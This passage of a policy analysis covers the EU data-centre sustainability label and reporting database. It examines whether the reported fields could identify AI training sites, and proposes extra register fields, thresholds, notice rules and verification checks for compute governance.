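The label probably identifies the site, but this is less certain. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the draft from March, included the site's name, operator, location, type and size band on the label. The summaries of the adopted act don't mention these fields, but Mondaq describes the nuclear indicators as the main change from the draft, which suggests the fields were kept. A public label would also make little sense if it didn't name the site.

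| Item | What the label shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | Grade from A to G | Adopted act |
| WUE | Grade from A to G | Adopted act |
| Renewable energy | Supply from on-site generation, purchase agreements and guarantees of origin | Adopted act |
| Nuclear energy | Supply from the same three sources | Adopted act |
| New clean capacity | Percentages for purchase agreements and guarantees of origin | Adopted act |
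| Grid services | Whether the site provides flexibility | Adopted act |
| Waste heat | Whether the site is ready to supply it for reuse | Adopted act |
| QR code | Link to the public entry | Adopted act |
| Name and operator | As in the operator's report | March draft |
| Location | NUTS 3 region | March draft |
| Type | Enterprise, colocation or co-hosting | March draft |
| Size | Band based on installed IT power | March draft |
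| Start of operation | Year and month | March draft |
| Reporting period | Period the figures cover | March draft |
| Cooling degree days | How warm the local weather was | March draft |

The label has no overall grade. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) describes a single A-to-G rating based on five measures, but the legal summaries mention classes only for PUE and WUE.

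Everything in the operator's report that is not on the label stays confidential. According to Infocom, even the figures behind the label become public only in the form shown on it. If the label gives only a PUE grade, as in the March draft, officials would have to keep the number itself secret.

The waste heat entry is similarly limited. A site that has the right equipment but has never supplied any heat could get the same mark as the 20 MW example site, which supplies a district heating network.

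### How the grades work

The adopted act has the same limits for A and G as the March draft. The limits for B to F below come from the draft and are probably unchanged, but the summaries of the adopted act don't give them.

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
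| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

With a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.2, the example site gets a B for both, though its WUE is right at the limit for that grade. Moving the meter closer to the machines would raise its PUE to about 1.22, which is still a B. But if all its water is freshwater, the same change would raise its WUE to 0.204 and lower its water grade to C, even though the site would use the same amount of water.

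Because both grades are based on ratios, they don't depend on the size of the site. These two hypothetical data centres would get the same grades:

| | 1 MW site | 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| IT energy in a year | 7 GWh | 3,500 GWh |
| Total energy | 8.4 GWh | 4,200 GWh |
| Freshwater | 1,050 m³ | 525,000 m³ |
| PUE | 1.2 (class B) | 1.2 (class B) |
| WUE | 0.15 (class B) | 0.15 (class B) |

If both sites were full of the illustrative accelerators used earlier, the small one could complete about 70% of a training run of 10^25 operations in a year, and the large one about 360 such runs. Both sites could also have the same percentages for energy sources.

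The size band in the March draft would distinguish these two sites but not large sites from one another, because the top band covers every site from 10 MW up. Adams writes in *What should sustainability standards for datacentres be in Europe?*, a Green Web Foundation post, that new capacity, particularly for AI, now tends to start at around 20 MW and often reaches hundreds of megawatts. Most of the sites that a register of AI training would need to tell apart would therefore be in the same band.

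### The label as a register entry

If the final act includes the identifying fields, the label will identify facilities fairly well. At present the public can't find out which data centres report. A name, an operator and a region should usually be enough to find a large campus with the help of news reports or building permits. But the label for a rented site would name only the landlord, not the AI developer using it.

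Public labels would also make gaps easier to find. Journalists could compare them with their own inventories and, if a site such as Google's in Eemshaven had no label, ask why. The operator might not have reported, or its country might not have confirmed the data in time. Adams notes that the March draft required the information to be machine-readable and allowed others to republish it. Researchers could therefore build a searchable list and keep old labels after they expired.

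Officials could also read the labels of sites in other countries, whose full entries they can't see. Dutch officials investigating a cluster that might extend into Belgium could at least look up the names and size bands of Belgian data centres.

The label is much worse at describing facilities, because it has no information about chips, servers or computing capacity. The size band could help outsiders list candidate sites, since only 55 entries in the first reporting round disclosed more than 10 MW. But they would need another source to tell which ones contained accelerators.

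Combined with the published national totals, however, the labels could reveal more than they do individually. In the earlier example of a country that gained one data centre and 100 MW in a year, an outsider could use named labels to check whether the other twelve sites were the same as before, and whether the added site was in the top band and had recently opened. The 100 MW would still be an estimate, because an existing site might have expanded, but it would be a much better one.

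### The Commission's reasons and the reactions

The Commission wants the label, like the reporting scheme, to make data centres easier to compare and more efficient. IO+ reports that Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for the Green Deal, said tripling capacity "cannot mean tripling the pressure" on grids, water and energy bills.

The Commission based the label on indicators that operators already reported. It argued in the spring that this meant "no additional burden" for them or for member states, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). That claim is less true of the adopted act, because operators will also have to report nuclear energy and some will have to move their meters.

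Adams welcomes the public link for each site but objects to keeping everything outside the label confidential. He points out that the label in the March draft didn't show whether a data centre generated its own electricity from fossil fuels, although operators would have to report this. Four MEPs from the Greek party PASOK have since asked the Commission whether it will publish each site's capacity, energy use and water use, and protect only genuinely sensitive information.

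Adams doubts that fines will persuade reluctant operators to report. Fines in the countries he looked at tend to be in the tens of thousands of euros, while even a 0.5 MW site probably spends at least €600,000 a year on electricity. At a similar price, the 20 MW example site would spend about €23 million a year, so a €50,000 fine would cost less than a day's electricity.

IO+, citing EUobserver, criticises the use of annual green certificates. A data centre that runs on coal power at night can buy enough certificates to appear fully renewable over the year. The final act's stricter conditions apply to the indicators for new capacity, so they don't fully solve this problem. But certificates can't improve either grade. If the example site bought them for the remaining 42 GWh of its energy use, its renewable share would rise from 75% to 100%, but its PUE grade would still be B.

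The technology trade association CCIA Europe has different complaints. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), it objects to using the same scale in Finland and southern Spain. This objection is reasonable because cooling takes more energy in a hot climate. The Commission will publish a document with the labels that explains the effect of climate, but the grades won't adjust for it. The association also complains that the new low-emission energy factor leaves out sources such as geothermal and clean hydrogen.

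CCIA Europe also argues that operators may use more energy to get a better water grade. Suppose the example site replaced evaporative cooling (PUE 1.15, WUE 0.9) with dry cooling (PUE 1.3, WUE 0.05). Each year it would save 119,000 cubic metres of water but use 21 GWh more energy. Its water grade would rise from F to A, while its energy grade would fall from A to C. The trade-off is therefore real, but the association goes too far when it says the scheme restricts evaporative cooling. The label shows both grades and sets no minimum for either, so an operator in a region with plenty of water can keep its evaporative system and explain its F for water.

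Uptime Intelligence expected operators to find the draft label broadly acceptable. DIGITALEUROPE complained about minimum standards on the grounds that reporting has not yet produced a robust baseline, but poor data could also lead to wrong labels. If an operator enters both energy figures in the same wrong unit, the PUE grade is still correct. If only one is wrong, the grade could be far off. Installed power doesn't affect the grades, but an operator that entered it in watts could put a small site in the same size band as the EU's largest AI campuses.

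## Whether the reported data can single out an AI training site

An official with access to every entry in the database could list the sites large enough to train a big AI model and estimate how much training each could do, but could not tell which of them actually train models, or for whom. Several fields give hints, but sites that serve finished models, run scientific simulations or mine cryptocurrency can report figures very similar to those from training sites.

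### What each field suggests

The table compares a site full of accelerators used for training with an ordinary cloud site. The temperature and traffic values are rough expectations and are not based on measurements from AI sites.

| Field | AI training site | Ordinary cloud site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 20 MW to several hundred MW | Under 1 MW to over 100 MW | Good on size, poor on purpose |
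| Average IT load as a share of installed power | About 60% at a busy site | 30–40% across all reporting sites | Moderate |
| Installed power per m² of computer room | 10–33 kW | 2–3 kW | Moderate |
| Start date | Mostly 2023 or later | Any year | Weak |
| Cooling-fluid temperature | Perhaps 40–50°C with liquid cooling | Perhaps 25–35°C with air cooling | Weak |
| Water per kWh of IT energy | Near zero to over 1 litre | Near zero to over 1 litre | Weak |
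| Data traffic per GWh of IT energy | Under 0.1 petabytes | Tens of petabytes | Weak |

Installed power is more useful for ruling out AI training sites than for identifying them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that colocation data centres typically have between 500 kW and 20 MW, while the largest cloud companies' sites can exceed 100 MW. A 2 MW site is too small for the largest training runs, but a 100 MW site could be used for something other than AI training, such as photo storage.

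Average load depends mostly on how many machines are in use. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power that servers with Nvidia H100 accelerators drew while training, fine-tuning and serving models. They then simulated a year at a 10 MW training and fine-tuning site and a 1 MW inference site, with these average loads:

| Share of servers in use | Load at the training site | Load at the inference site |
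|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% of rated power | 26% of rated power |
| 40% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |

The inference site has the higher load in every row, so a high load isn't evidence of training. A reported load of 50% could come from a training site with about two-thirds of its servers in use or an inference site with a little over half in use.

Ordinary data centres seem to run at lower loads than AI training sites. The European Commission's first-round totals of 3.7 GW of capacity and 14.1 TWh of energy use, with an average PUE of 1.36, imply an average IT load of about 32% of capacity. Excluding roughly 800 MW of French capacity that may be an error raises the average to about 40%. These averages cover all kinds of data centre, and a well-run cloud site could easily exceed them.

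Power per square metre is probably the best hint that a site contains accelerators. Traditional sites use 7–10 kW per rack, while AI sites can reach 30–100 kW, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Assuming three square metres per rack, including aisle space, that is 2–3 kW per square metre for a traditional site and 10–33 kW for an AI site. The official could calculate power per square metre from two reported fields, and few ordinary sites should come close to 10 kW.

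The European Commission's chart of power density in the first round ends at about 13.5 kW per square metre, so an AI site with dense racks would be at or beyond the top of the scale. But the researchers considered 80 of the 770 density values potentially unreliable, mostly because they were zero or implausibly low. Empty floor space can also hide an AI site. A 20 MW cluster with 50 kW racks needs about 1,200 square metres, which gives a density of 16.7 kW per square metre. If the operator has built 6,000 square metres of computer room to leave space for expansion, the density falls to 3.3 kW per square metre, close to an ordinary site's.

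The start date is weak evidence on its own, because companies have also opened many ordinary cloud sites since 2023, and an older building that now holds accelerators keeps its original date. Comparing several years of reports would help more. If a site's installed power rises from 5 to 20 MW while its computer room stays the same size, the operator has probably replaced ordinary servers with accelerators.

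Vercellino and colleagues note that advanced AI facilities typically use liquid cooling, alone or with air. Liquid carries heat away more effectively than air, so operators can let it get warmer. But supercomputers often use liquid cooling too. The reported temperature is also an average over all measurement points, so a site with half its points at 45°C and half at 30°C would report 37.5°C. The European Commission's researchers found all 645 temperatures they tested plausible, but their test accepted anything from 15 to 60°C.

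Water use depends on the cooling system and the climate. In the first reporting round, average water usage effectiveness (WUE) ranged from 0.07 litres per kWh in one country to 1.28 in another, and sites above 10 MW averaged 0.70. The European Commission's researchers calculated these averages from only 458 sites, excluding those that reported zero water. AI sites with closed liquid cooling could be among the excluded sites, so even a very low figure would not distinguish an AI site from other dry-cooled data centres.

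In theory, traffic could be the most useful field for distinguishing training from other work. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. If the 20 MW example site downloaded the dataset again for each of fourteen training runs in a year, it would receive less than one petabyte, or about 0.006 petabytes per GWh of IT energy. A cloud site of the same size that sent out an average of one terabit per second would send about 3,900 petabytes a year, or 28 per GWh.

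Inference falls somewhere in between in data traffic per unit of energy. The inference site simulated by Vercellino and colleagues answered about 1.2 billion prompts a day with 80% of its servers in use. Assuming 10 kilobytes for each prompt and answer, the site would transfer about 0.8 petabytes per GWh, over a hundred times the figure for training.

These differences are large enough to show up even in rough estimates, but there are exceptions. Training on video requires far more incoming data than training on text, and a run split between sites involves constant traffic between them. The 2026 Regulation would also remove the traffic fields, so the official would lose the figures that might best distinguish training from inference.

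### From power to training compute

If the official assumes that a site contains nothing but accelerators, its power gives a rough estimate of how much training it could do:

accelerators = IT power ÷ power per accelerator

FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves during training, not the share of servers in use. The illustrative accelerator from earlier sections draws 1.4 kW, has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation.

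These inputs roughly match an H100. An H100 server with eight accelerators is rated at 10.2 kW and peaked at 8.4 kW in a test cited by Vercellino and colleagues, or 1.05 to 1.28 kW per accelerator. The rest of the 1.4 kW allows for network and storage equipment. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format common in training. The 40% is an assumption, close to what developers have reported for some large runs.

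One megawatt then supplies about 714 accelerators, which together perform 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 9 × 10^24 a year. At an average load of 16 MW, the 20 MW example site would pass 10^25 operations in about 25 days.

This may underestimate how much computing the site does. The H100 server in the test peaked at 82% of its rated power, and 82% of 20 MW is 16.4 MW. An average load of 16 MW could therefore mean that nearly all of the roughly 14,300 accelerators that fit into 20 MW were busy throughout the year. In that case the site would need only 20 days.

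Newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and uses roughly 2 kW per accelerator, including its share of the server and network. At the same utilisation, one megawatt supports about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in a year, and the 16 MW load passes 10^25 in about 16 days.

The next table reverses the calculation and gives the IT power needed to finish a run in 100 days:

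| Size of training run | With H100-type chips | With B200-type chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 41 MW | 26 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 203 MW | 129 MW |

Size alone is a poor way to identify sites that could train a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The first reporting round contained 272 sites above 2 MW, many of them large enough to reach the threshold if they were full of accelerators. If the training run could take a year, a site of a little over 1 MW could reach it even with H100-type chips, and 457 sites were above 1 MW.

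For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the list is much shorter. The reporting sites had a combined 3.7 GW in 2023. Even if every other site was at the bottom of its size band, there was room for only about a dozen sites of 200 MW, and there were probably far fewer. Size could become an even better filter for the largest runs. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites forecasts that a single frontier training run could draw 4–16 GW by 2030, more than all the sites in the first round combined.

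The estimates have wide margins because the database doesn't identify the chips. With H100-type chips at 1.5 kW and 30% utilisation, one megawatt yields about 6 × 10^24 operations in a year. With B200-type chips at 50% utilisation, it yields about 1.8 × 10^25, and an 8-bit number format could double that, making the highest estimate nearly six times the lowest. The energy needed for an operation also varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia A100 chips showing that an energy total therefore limits the possible computation only loosely.

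All these figures are estimates of capacity and assume that the whole site trains models all year.

### Sites that look like training sites

Inference sites are the hardest to rule out, because they can use the same chips, racks and cooling as training sites. They may also use more energy overall. Inference can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime if the model serves billions of requests, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. Companies often build a site for either training or inference, but they can switch it to the other later.

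Location might help a little. Companies tend to put inference sites near their users, often in cities, where the available power limits their size. A 200 MW site in a sparsely populated region is therefore more likely to train models than a 5 MW site in Frankfurt. But it could instead run inference for uses where a slightly slower response is acceptable, or do ordinary cloud work.

A supercomputer for scientific research can have dense racks, liquid cooling, a high load and little outside traffic. The official could usually recognise it from its name and operator, such as a university or a national computing centre. But some of these machines contain thousands of accelerators, and researchers also use them to train AI models, so removing them all from the list would be wrong.

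A cryptocurrency mine also uses a lot of power and moves little data. Its machines do the same calculation all day, so its average load could be close to its installed power, above the 82% that the H100 server reached at its peak. An official who didn't know the operator could therefore mistake a 20 MW mine for a very busy AI site, even though many mines use chips designed only for mining, which can't train a model.

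### Training sites that look ordinary

In a mixed colocation hall, ordinary servers can hide a large cluster. Suppose a 20 MW site holds 5 MW of accelerators in 50 kW racks and 15 MW of ordinary servers in 8 kW racks. At three square metres per rack, the accelerators take up 300 square metres and the servers 5,625. The site would report about 3.4 kW per square metre, only slightly more than the 2.7 kW of a site full of ordinary servers, but its accelerators could perform 10^25 operations in about 81 days.

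The other fields have the same problem. The servers' data traffic would far exceed the training run's, and the site's average temperature would fall between those of the two cooling systems. If the customer with the accelerators left after six months, the annual figures would be even harder to interpret.

A developer could also spread one run over several sites, perhaps simply because no single site has enough power. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 41 MW of H100-type chips. Split evenly over five sites, that is just over 8 MW each, which would put none of them in the top size band. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument that investigators could still detect split training if they could identify the type of work on each host machine. The database has a separate entry for each site and no information about individual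 machines.

### What finer power readings can reveal

Researchers can distinguish training from other work fairly well, but they need far more frequent readings than one total per year. The most detailed measurements are in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and took ten million readings per second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered seventeen AI models and twenty-five non-AI workloads.

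A classifier first identified which recordings showed AI work, then labelled that work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. The result is strong for one chip in a laboratory, but a large site has thousands of chips, and the official can't attach a probe to each one.

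The chips' sensors are another option. Rahman and Tajdari used once-per-second readings of power and other physical quantities, which Nvidia chips already provide, to separate training from inference and other work. But they pass through software that the operator controls, so an official would have to trust the readings.

A single meter for the whole facility would be more practical. In a large training run, all the accelerators compute at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once per second. Power falls by about 30% during each exchange, so the site's total load rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference load has no such rhythm because requests arrive irregularly.

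*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this rhythm. The software cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping sixteen-second pieces and calculates the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next, even if it drifts, since a slow chip or an overloaded network link can change the pace of the whole run. A simpler method that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady pace, but only 23% of runs whose pace varied moderately.

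With at least two readings per second, the drift-tolerant method found at least 96% of training runs and raised false alarms for 1% of inference recordings. It found only 33% of runs with one reading per second, and did no better than chance with one every two seconds. Even with twenty readings per second, it found only 32% of runs if the meter averaged each reading over a full second.

These results are promising but come from simulated data, because companies don't share facility-scale measurements. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build their model of inference themselves and didn't check it against recordings from real sites. Their method also detects the rhythm regardless of its cause, so inference on large batches of stored requests, or other computations that repeat in a regular cycle, could trigger it too.

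Averaging explains why annual figures are so much worse. If a meter averages over τ seconds, it reduces the size of a swing with frequency f by this factor:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Averaging power over half a second leaves 64% of the size of a swing that repeats once per second, and averaging over one second removes the swing. Averaging over a year leaves at most a hundred-millionth of it. At the 20 MW example site, a 5 MW swing would shrink to no more than 0.05 watts, far too little to find in an annual total.

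Hourly readings would still show slower patterns. At that resolution, training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load, while inference follows users' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the difference was less clear. Load at the inference site rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. But the training site, which ran many small jobs, also had a daily pattern, and both patterns faded as the sites became busier. Hourly readings might identify one enormous training run that lasts for months, but they would be less reliable for a site with many customers.

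### How far a shortlist would get

The official could still usefully sort the entries by installed power, recalculate implausible values and then look for high power per square metre. The operator's name may be a better clue than any measurement. If an AI developer runs its own large data centre instead of renting space, the official knows whose it is and can guess what it contains, but not whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

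Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms, because AI training sites are a minority. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* cites estimates that AI accounts for roughly 10–20% of data-centre electricity. The share has probably grown since, and it includes inference as well as training. Suppose 15 of 100 large sites train AI models, and a test based on density and load flags 80% of them but also 20% of the others. The official would get a list of 12 training sites and 17 other sites, and three training sites would be missing from it.

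That list would be much easier to investigate than the original hundred. The official could rule out a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at a site with only 2 MW, whatever its operator said. But to find out which of the 29 sites train models, and for which developers, the official would have to ask the operators or their customers, or inspect the sites.

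## The fields and checks an AI facility register would need

Seven more fields would let officials see which sites contain large groups of linked accelerators and who controls them. Operators or their customers already have most of this information. Officials could check the hardware fields against electricity meters, sales records and inspections, but they would have few ways to check what the machines are doing.

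### Registers of chips and registers of sites

The idea of an AI facility register comes from compute governance, the study of how governments could use AI hardware to oversee AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) distinguishes between visibility (knowing who has the hardware and what they do with it), allocation (influencing who gets it) and enforcement. It lists an international chip registry and compulsory compute reporting as ways to improve visibility, which helps regulators decide where to investigate.

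Later proposals differ on what to register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chip makers and their suppliers report production, specifications and sales to an international body. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require anyone with a chip cluster above a certain size to declare it to their own government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss registers of both chips and data centres. They expect tracking chips to be more reliable because few companies make chips, while a secret data centre may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading training over many sites.

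This is a good argument against relying on the EU database alone. But Scher and Thiergart are mostly concerned with governments that hide AI projects from each other, whereas an EU regulator would mostly deal with companies that have a landlord, a grid connection and a tax number. A register of sites is a reasonable start for such companies, and the database already has operator accounts and permanent identifiers.

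### Seven additional fields

| Field | Question it answers | Who has the information | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator model and count | Does the site contain AI hardware, and how much? | The owner of the machines | Low: an inventory count |
| Total peak speed | How much arithmetic could the site do? | Anyone who knows the model and count | Almost none if the database calculates it |
| Largest linked group | How many accelerators could train one model together? | Whoever runs the network | Moderate: requires a network plan |
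| Main use | Does the site train models, serve them or do something else? | The company running the software | Moderate, and commercially sensitive |
| Main customer | Whom should officials ask about the training? | The operator, or a cloud company renting from it | Low, but commercially sensitive |
| Exact location | Which building is it? | The operator | Almost none, but a leak could help attackers |
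| Campus identifier | Which entries belong together? | The national coordinator, with help from landlords | Low: assigned once |

The first field, the number of accelerators, needs a clear unit. The glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an accelerator as a circuit board with an AI chip, memory and other components, and a server as an enclosed unit containing several accelerators. An operator that counted eight-accelerator servers instead of accelerators would report an eighth of the real number. The Commission would also need to list which accelerator models count and update the list as new chips come out.

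With a list of accelerator counts by model, the database could multiply each count by a standard speed for that model. The Commission would have to choose one number format for all models, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. The database could then leave accelerators out of the server-capacity score, which is a poor measure of them anyway.

A field for the largest group of linked accelerators would help distinguish a training cluster from many small, separate systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that regulators need to know how a cluster is configured and which devices belong to it, because a developer could otherwise report only part of its training. The Commission could count two accelerators as linked if a network of at least 100 gigabits per second connects them, a speed the United States used in an earlier reporting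 rule. The field would then show the largest group that could work together, even if a cloud company normally rents out the accelerators eight at a time. If the group extends into other data centres, the entry should include their identifiers.

A site's main use is harder to define. The form would need a rule that generating trial answers for reinforcement learning counts as training, and operators of sites that do both training and inference would have to report a rough split of accelerator time between the two.

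A data centre's main customer may be a cloud company that rents a hall and leases its machines to an AI developer. The landlord may not know who the developer is. The customer field should therefore name both the landlord's customer and any company that controls most of the accelerators for, say, three months or longer.

Requiring an exact location would go against the March 2026 draft, which would replace the municipality with a larger region. An emergency contact would also help officials, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends one for registers of AI models. The campus identifier would link the two operators' separate entries for the 90 MW cluster. National coordinators would have to assign the identifier, since neither operator can see the other's entry.

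If the Commission could add only three fields, the best choices would be the accelerator model and count, the largest linked group and the main customer. Main use is the easiest field to leave out, because officials would find it hardest to check.

### Where to set the threshold

The best-known threshold for large clusters comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required cloud providers to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still showed such reporting is practical, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

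Scher and Thiergart suggest a much lower threshold for data centres, 1 MW of power use, which they equate with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They would include sites without AI chips because their owners could install them later. The table compares several thresholds, using the illustrative H100-type accelerator from earlier sections. The last column counts data centres of all kinds.

| Threshold | Accelerators | Time to perform 10^25 operations | Sites above it in the first reporting round |
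|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW | 357 | 2.2 years | 608 |
| 1 MW | 714 | 1.1 years | 457 |
| 10 MW | 7,143 | 41 days | 55 |
| 10^18 operations per second | 1,000 (1.4 MW) | 289 days | Unknown |
| 10^19 operations per second | 10,000 (14 MW) | 29 days | Unknown |
| 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 (140 MW) | 3 days | Unknown |

The American threshold would miss the 20 MW example site, even though that site could exceed the AI Act's threshold in less than a month. A 500 kW threshold would miss very little, but most operators above it have no accelerators, so they would have nothing to enter in the new fields.

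Power thresholds also become less strict as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the power needed for 10^18 operations per second would fall from 1.4 MW to about 0.34 MW in three years. A threshold based on computing speed would still cover such a cluster in principle, but the 500 kW rule would keep it out of the database if it had its own small building.

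A combination of power and computing thresholds would probably work best. The Commission could keep 500 kW as the general threshold and ask every reporting operator for the model and number of any accelerators. Sites with at least 10^18 operations per second would complete the other fields, and those with at least 10^19 would also have to give advance notice and accept inspections. For both computing thresholds, officials should count all linked accelerators, including those in other buildings.

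The lower limit makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting up a training run. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 of the illustrative accelerators. A developer could divide them among five sites and keep each site below 10^19 operations per second. Keeping each site below 10^18 would take about 30 sites, and the operator of any site above 500 kW would still have to report its accelerators.

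### Notice before opening and after expansion

Yearly reports are too slow for a register of large AI training sites. Suppose an AI developer has 12,800 of the illustrative accelerators at the 20 MW example site. They draw 17.9 MW, and other customers' ordinary servers account for the rest. The accelerators could perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days, so even a notice due a month after opening could arrive after the training run had finished.

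The operator of such a site could instead give notice sixty days before the accelerators start running. The notice would need to include only the location, the main customer, and the expected number and model of accelerators. The 2026 Regulation allows forecasts for unopened sites, but they could not replace this notice because they are voluntary.

Proposals for registers of AI models offer some guidance on how often a facility register should be updated. *AI Model Registries* describes a US plan from September 2024 for quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months. The paper recommends updates twice a year instead, on the grounds that quarterly reporting is too burdensome and yearly reporting too slow. It also recommends a complete new submission if a model grows by 20% on certain measures.

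The 20% rule would suit data centres too. At the example site, the developer could add up to 2,559 accelerators before the operator had to send a new notice. The increase should be measured from the last full report. Otherwise, four successive additions of 19% could double the site's capacity without requiring a new notice.

The rule should also use peak speed instead of power. If the developer replaced its accelerators with B200-type chips, it could run about 8,960 of them on the same 17.9 MW of installed power, and the site's peak speed would rise by more than half.

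### Which false statements officials could catch

No existing scheme has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Hardware is easier to check because it stays in one place for long periods and other companies have records of it.

| Check | False statement it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-connection and meter records | Installed power or energy use that is too low | Misses electricity generated on site |
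| Purchase and import records | Too few accelerators, or an older model than the real one | Owners can resell or move the machines |
| Satellite images | No new building or extension, or a false opening date | Cannot show what kind of computers are inside |
| Inspection | A wrong model, count, location or linked group | Shows the site only on the day of the visit |

Grid companies know about large sites before they open, because someone has to apply for a connection. Officials could compare these applications with the database and ask about any large data centre without an entry. They could also use meter readings to catch an operator that understated all its figures by the same proportion.

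Electricity use can also help check the number of accelerators, a method that Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. If the example site declared only 6,400 accelerators, its declared equipment could use about 97 GWh a year at full power. Its meter shows 140 GWh of IT energy, so the site must have undeclared equipment.

But a smaller lie might go unnoticed. If the operator declared 10,000 accelerators, they could use at most about 141 GWh a year, just above the metered figure. An official should be suspicious of a site where every machine seems to run at full power all year, but the figures alone would not prove anything. The 2,800 undeclared accelerators could perform 10^25 operations in just over 100 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method works poorly at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and other equipment, as many colocation sites do.

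Sales records would expose this lie if the seller recorded 12,800 accelerators for delivery to the site. Import records are less useful on their own, because once a chip has cleared customs in one member state, its owner can move it to another without a new declaration. Officials would also need a record of later sales and moves, which is why Scher and Thiergart's chip registry would require an update whenever a chip changes owner or location.

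Satellite images are best for finding buildings that nobody has reported. According to the proposed treaty, large data centres are visible from above and usually give off a distinctive pattern of heat. But Scher and Thiergart think images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, though its cooling equipment could help, and are unlikely to show whether it is used for AI. Under the treaty, people would visit suspicious sites, perhaps even every aluminium smelter in case someone has secretly turned one into a data centre. For an EU register, it would make more sense to start by visiting large sites whose records disagree.

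An inspector could count racks, follow network cables and compare the machines with the declared list. The inspector would not need to open every server. If a tenth of the example site's 1,600 accelerator servers contained a newer model than declared, a random check of 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would also have to look in the other rooms, because a sample of declared servers cannot reveal undeclared ones. Ordinary serial numbers can be forged, so purchase records would still be useful.

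None of these checks would reliably expose an operator that reported inference when its customer was training a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible solution in which a site keeps records of what its chips do and a verifier reruns some of the work. The verifier would need either access to secret code and data or a computing facility that both sides trust. For now, officials could compare the customer's statement with the developer's own account of its training, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. A false answer would then carry some risk, but a careful liar might still go undetected.

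### When the landlord does not know what is in the hall

Colocation operators may not know which accelerators their customers have installed, and so may be unable to report them. The 2024 Regulation partly addresses this by letting operators collect figures from customers through an anonymous internal system. Each customer could enter its accelerator models and counts without giving its name, and the operator would report the totals. Customers could also enter the size of their largest group of linked accelerators, and the operator could report the largest size entered.

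An anonymous system would work fairly well in a building with fifty small customers, but badly at the example site. The landlord knows from its contracts that one customer has about 90% of the power, so it would know who had reported the 12,800 accelerators. Anonymity would also leave out the main customer's name, which is one of the most important fields. If a customer mistakenly entered the number of servers instead of accelerators, the operator couldn't ask it to correct the figure.

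If a developer links halls rented from two landlords into one cluster, each landlord might receive an anonymous figure for its half, with no way of knowing that the halves belong together. The existing provision is optional for operators and customers, and it covers only the measurements in Annex II of the Regulation. To use the same system for the accelerator fields, the Commission would have to add them to that annex.

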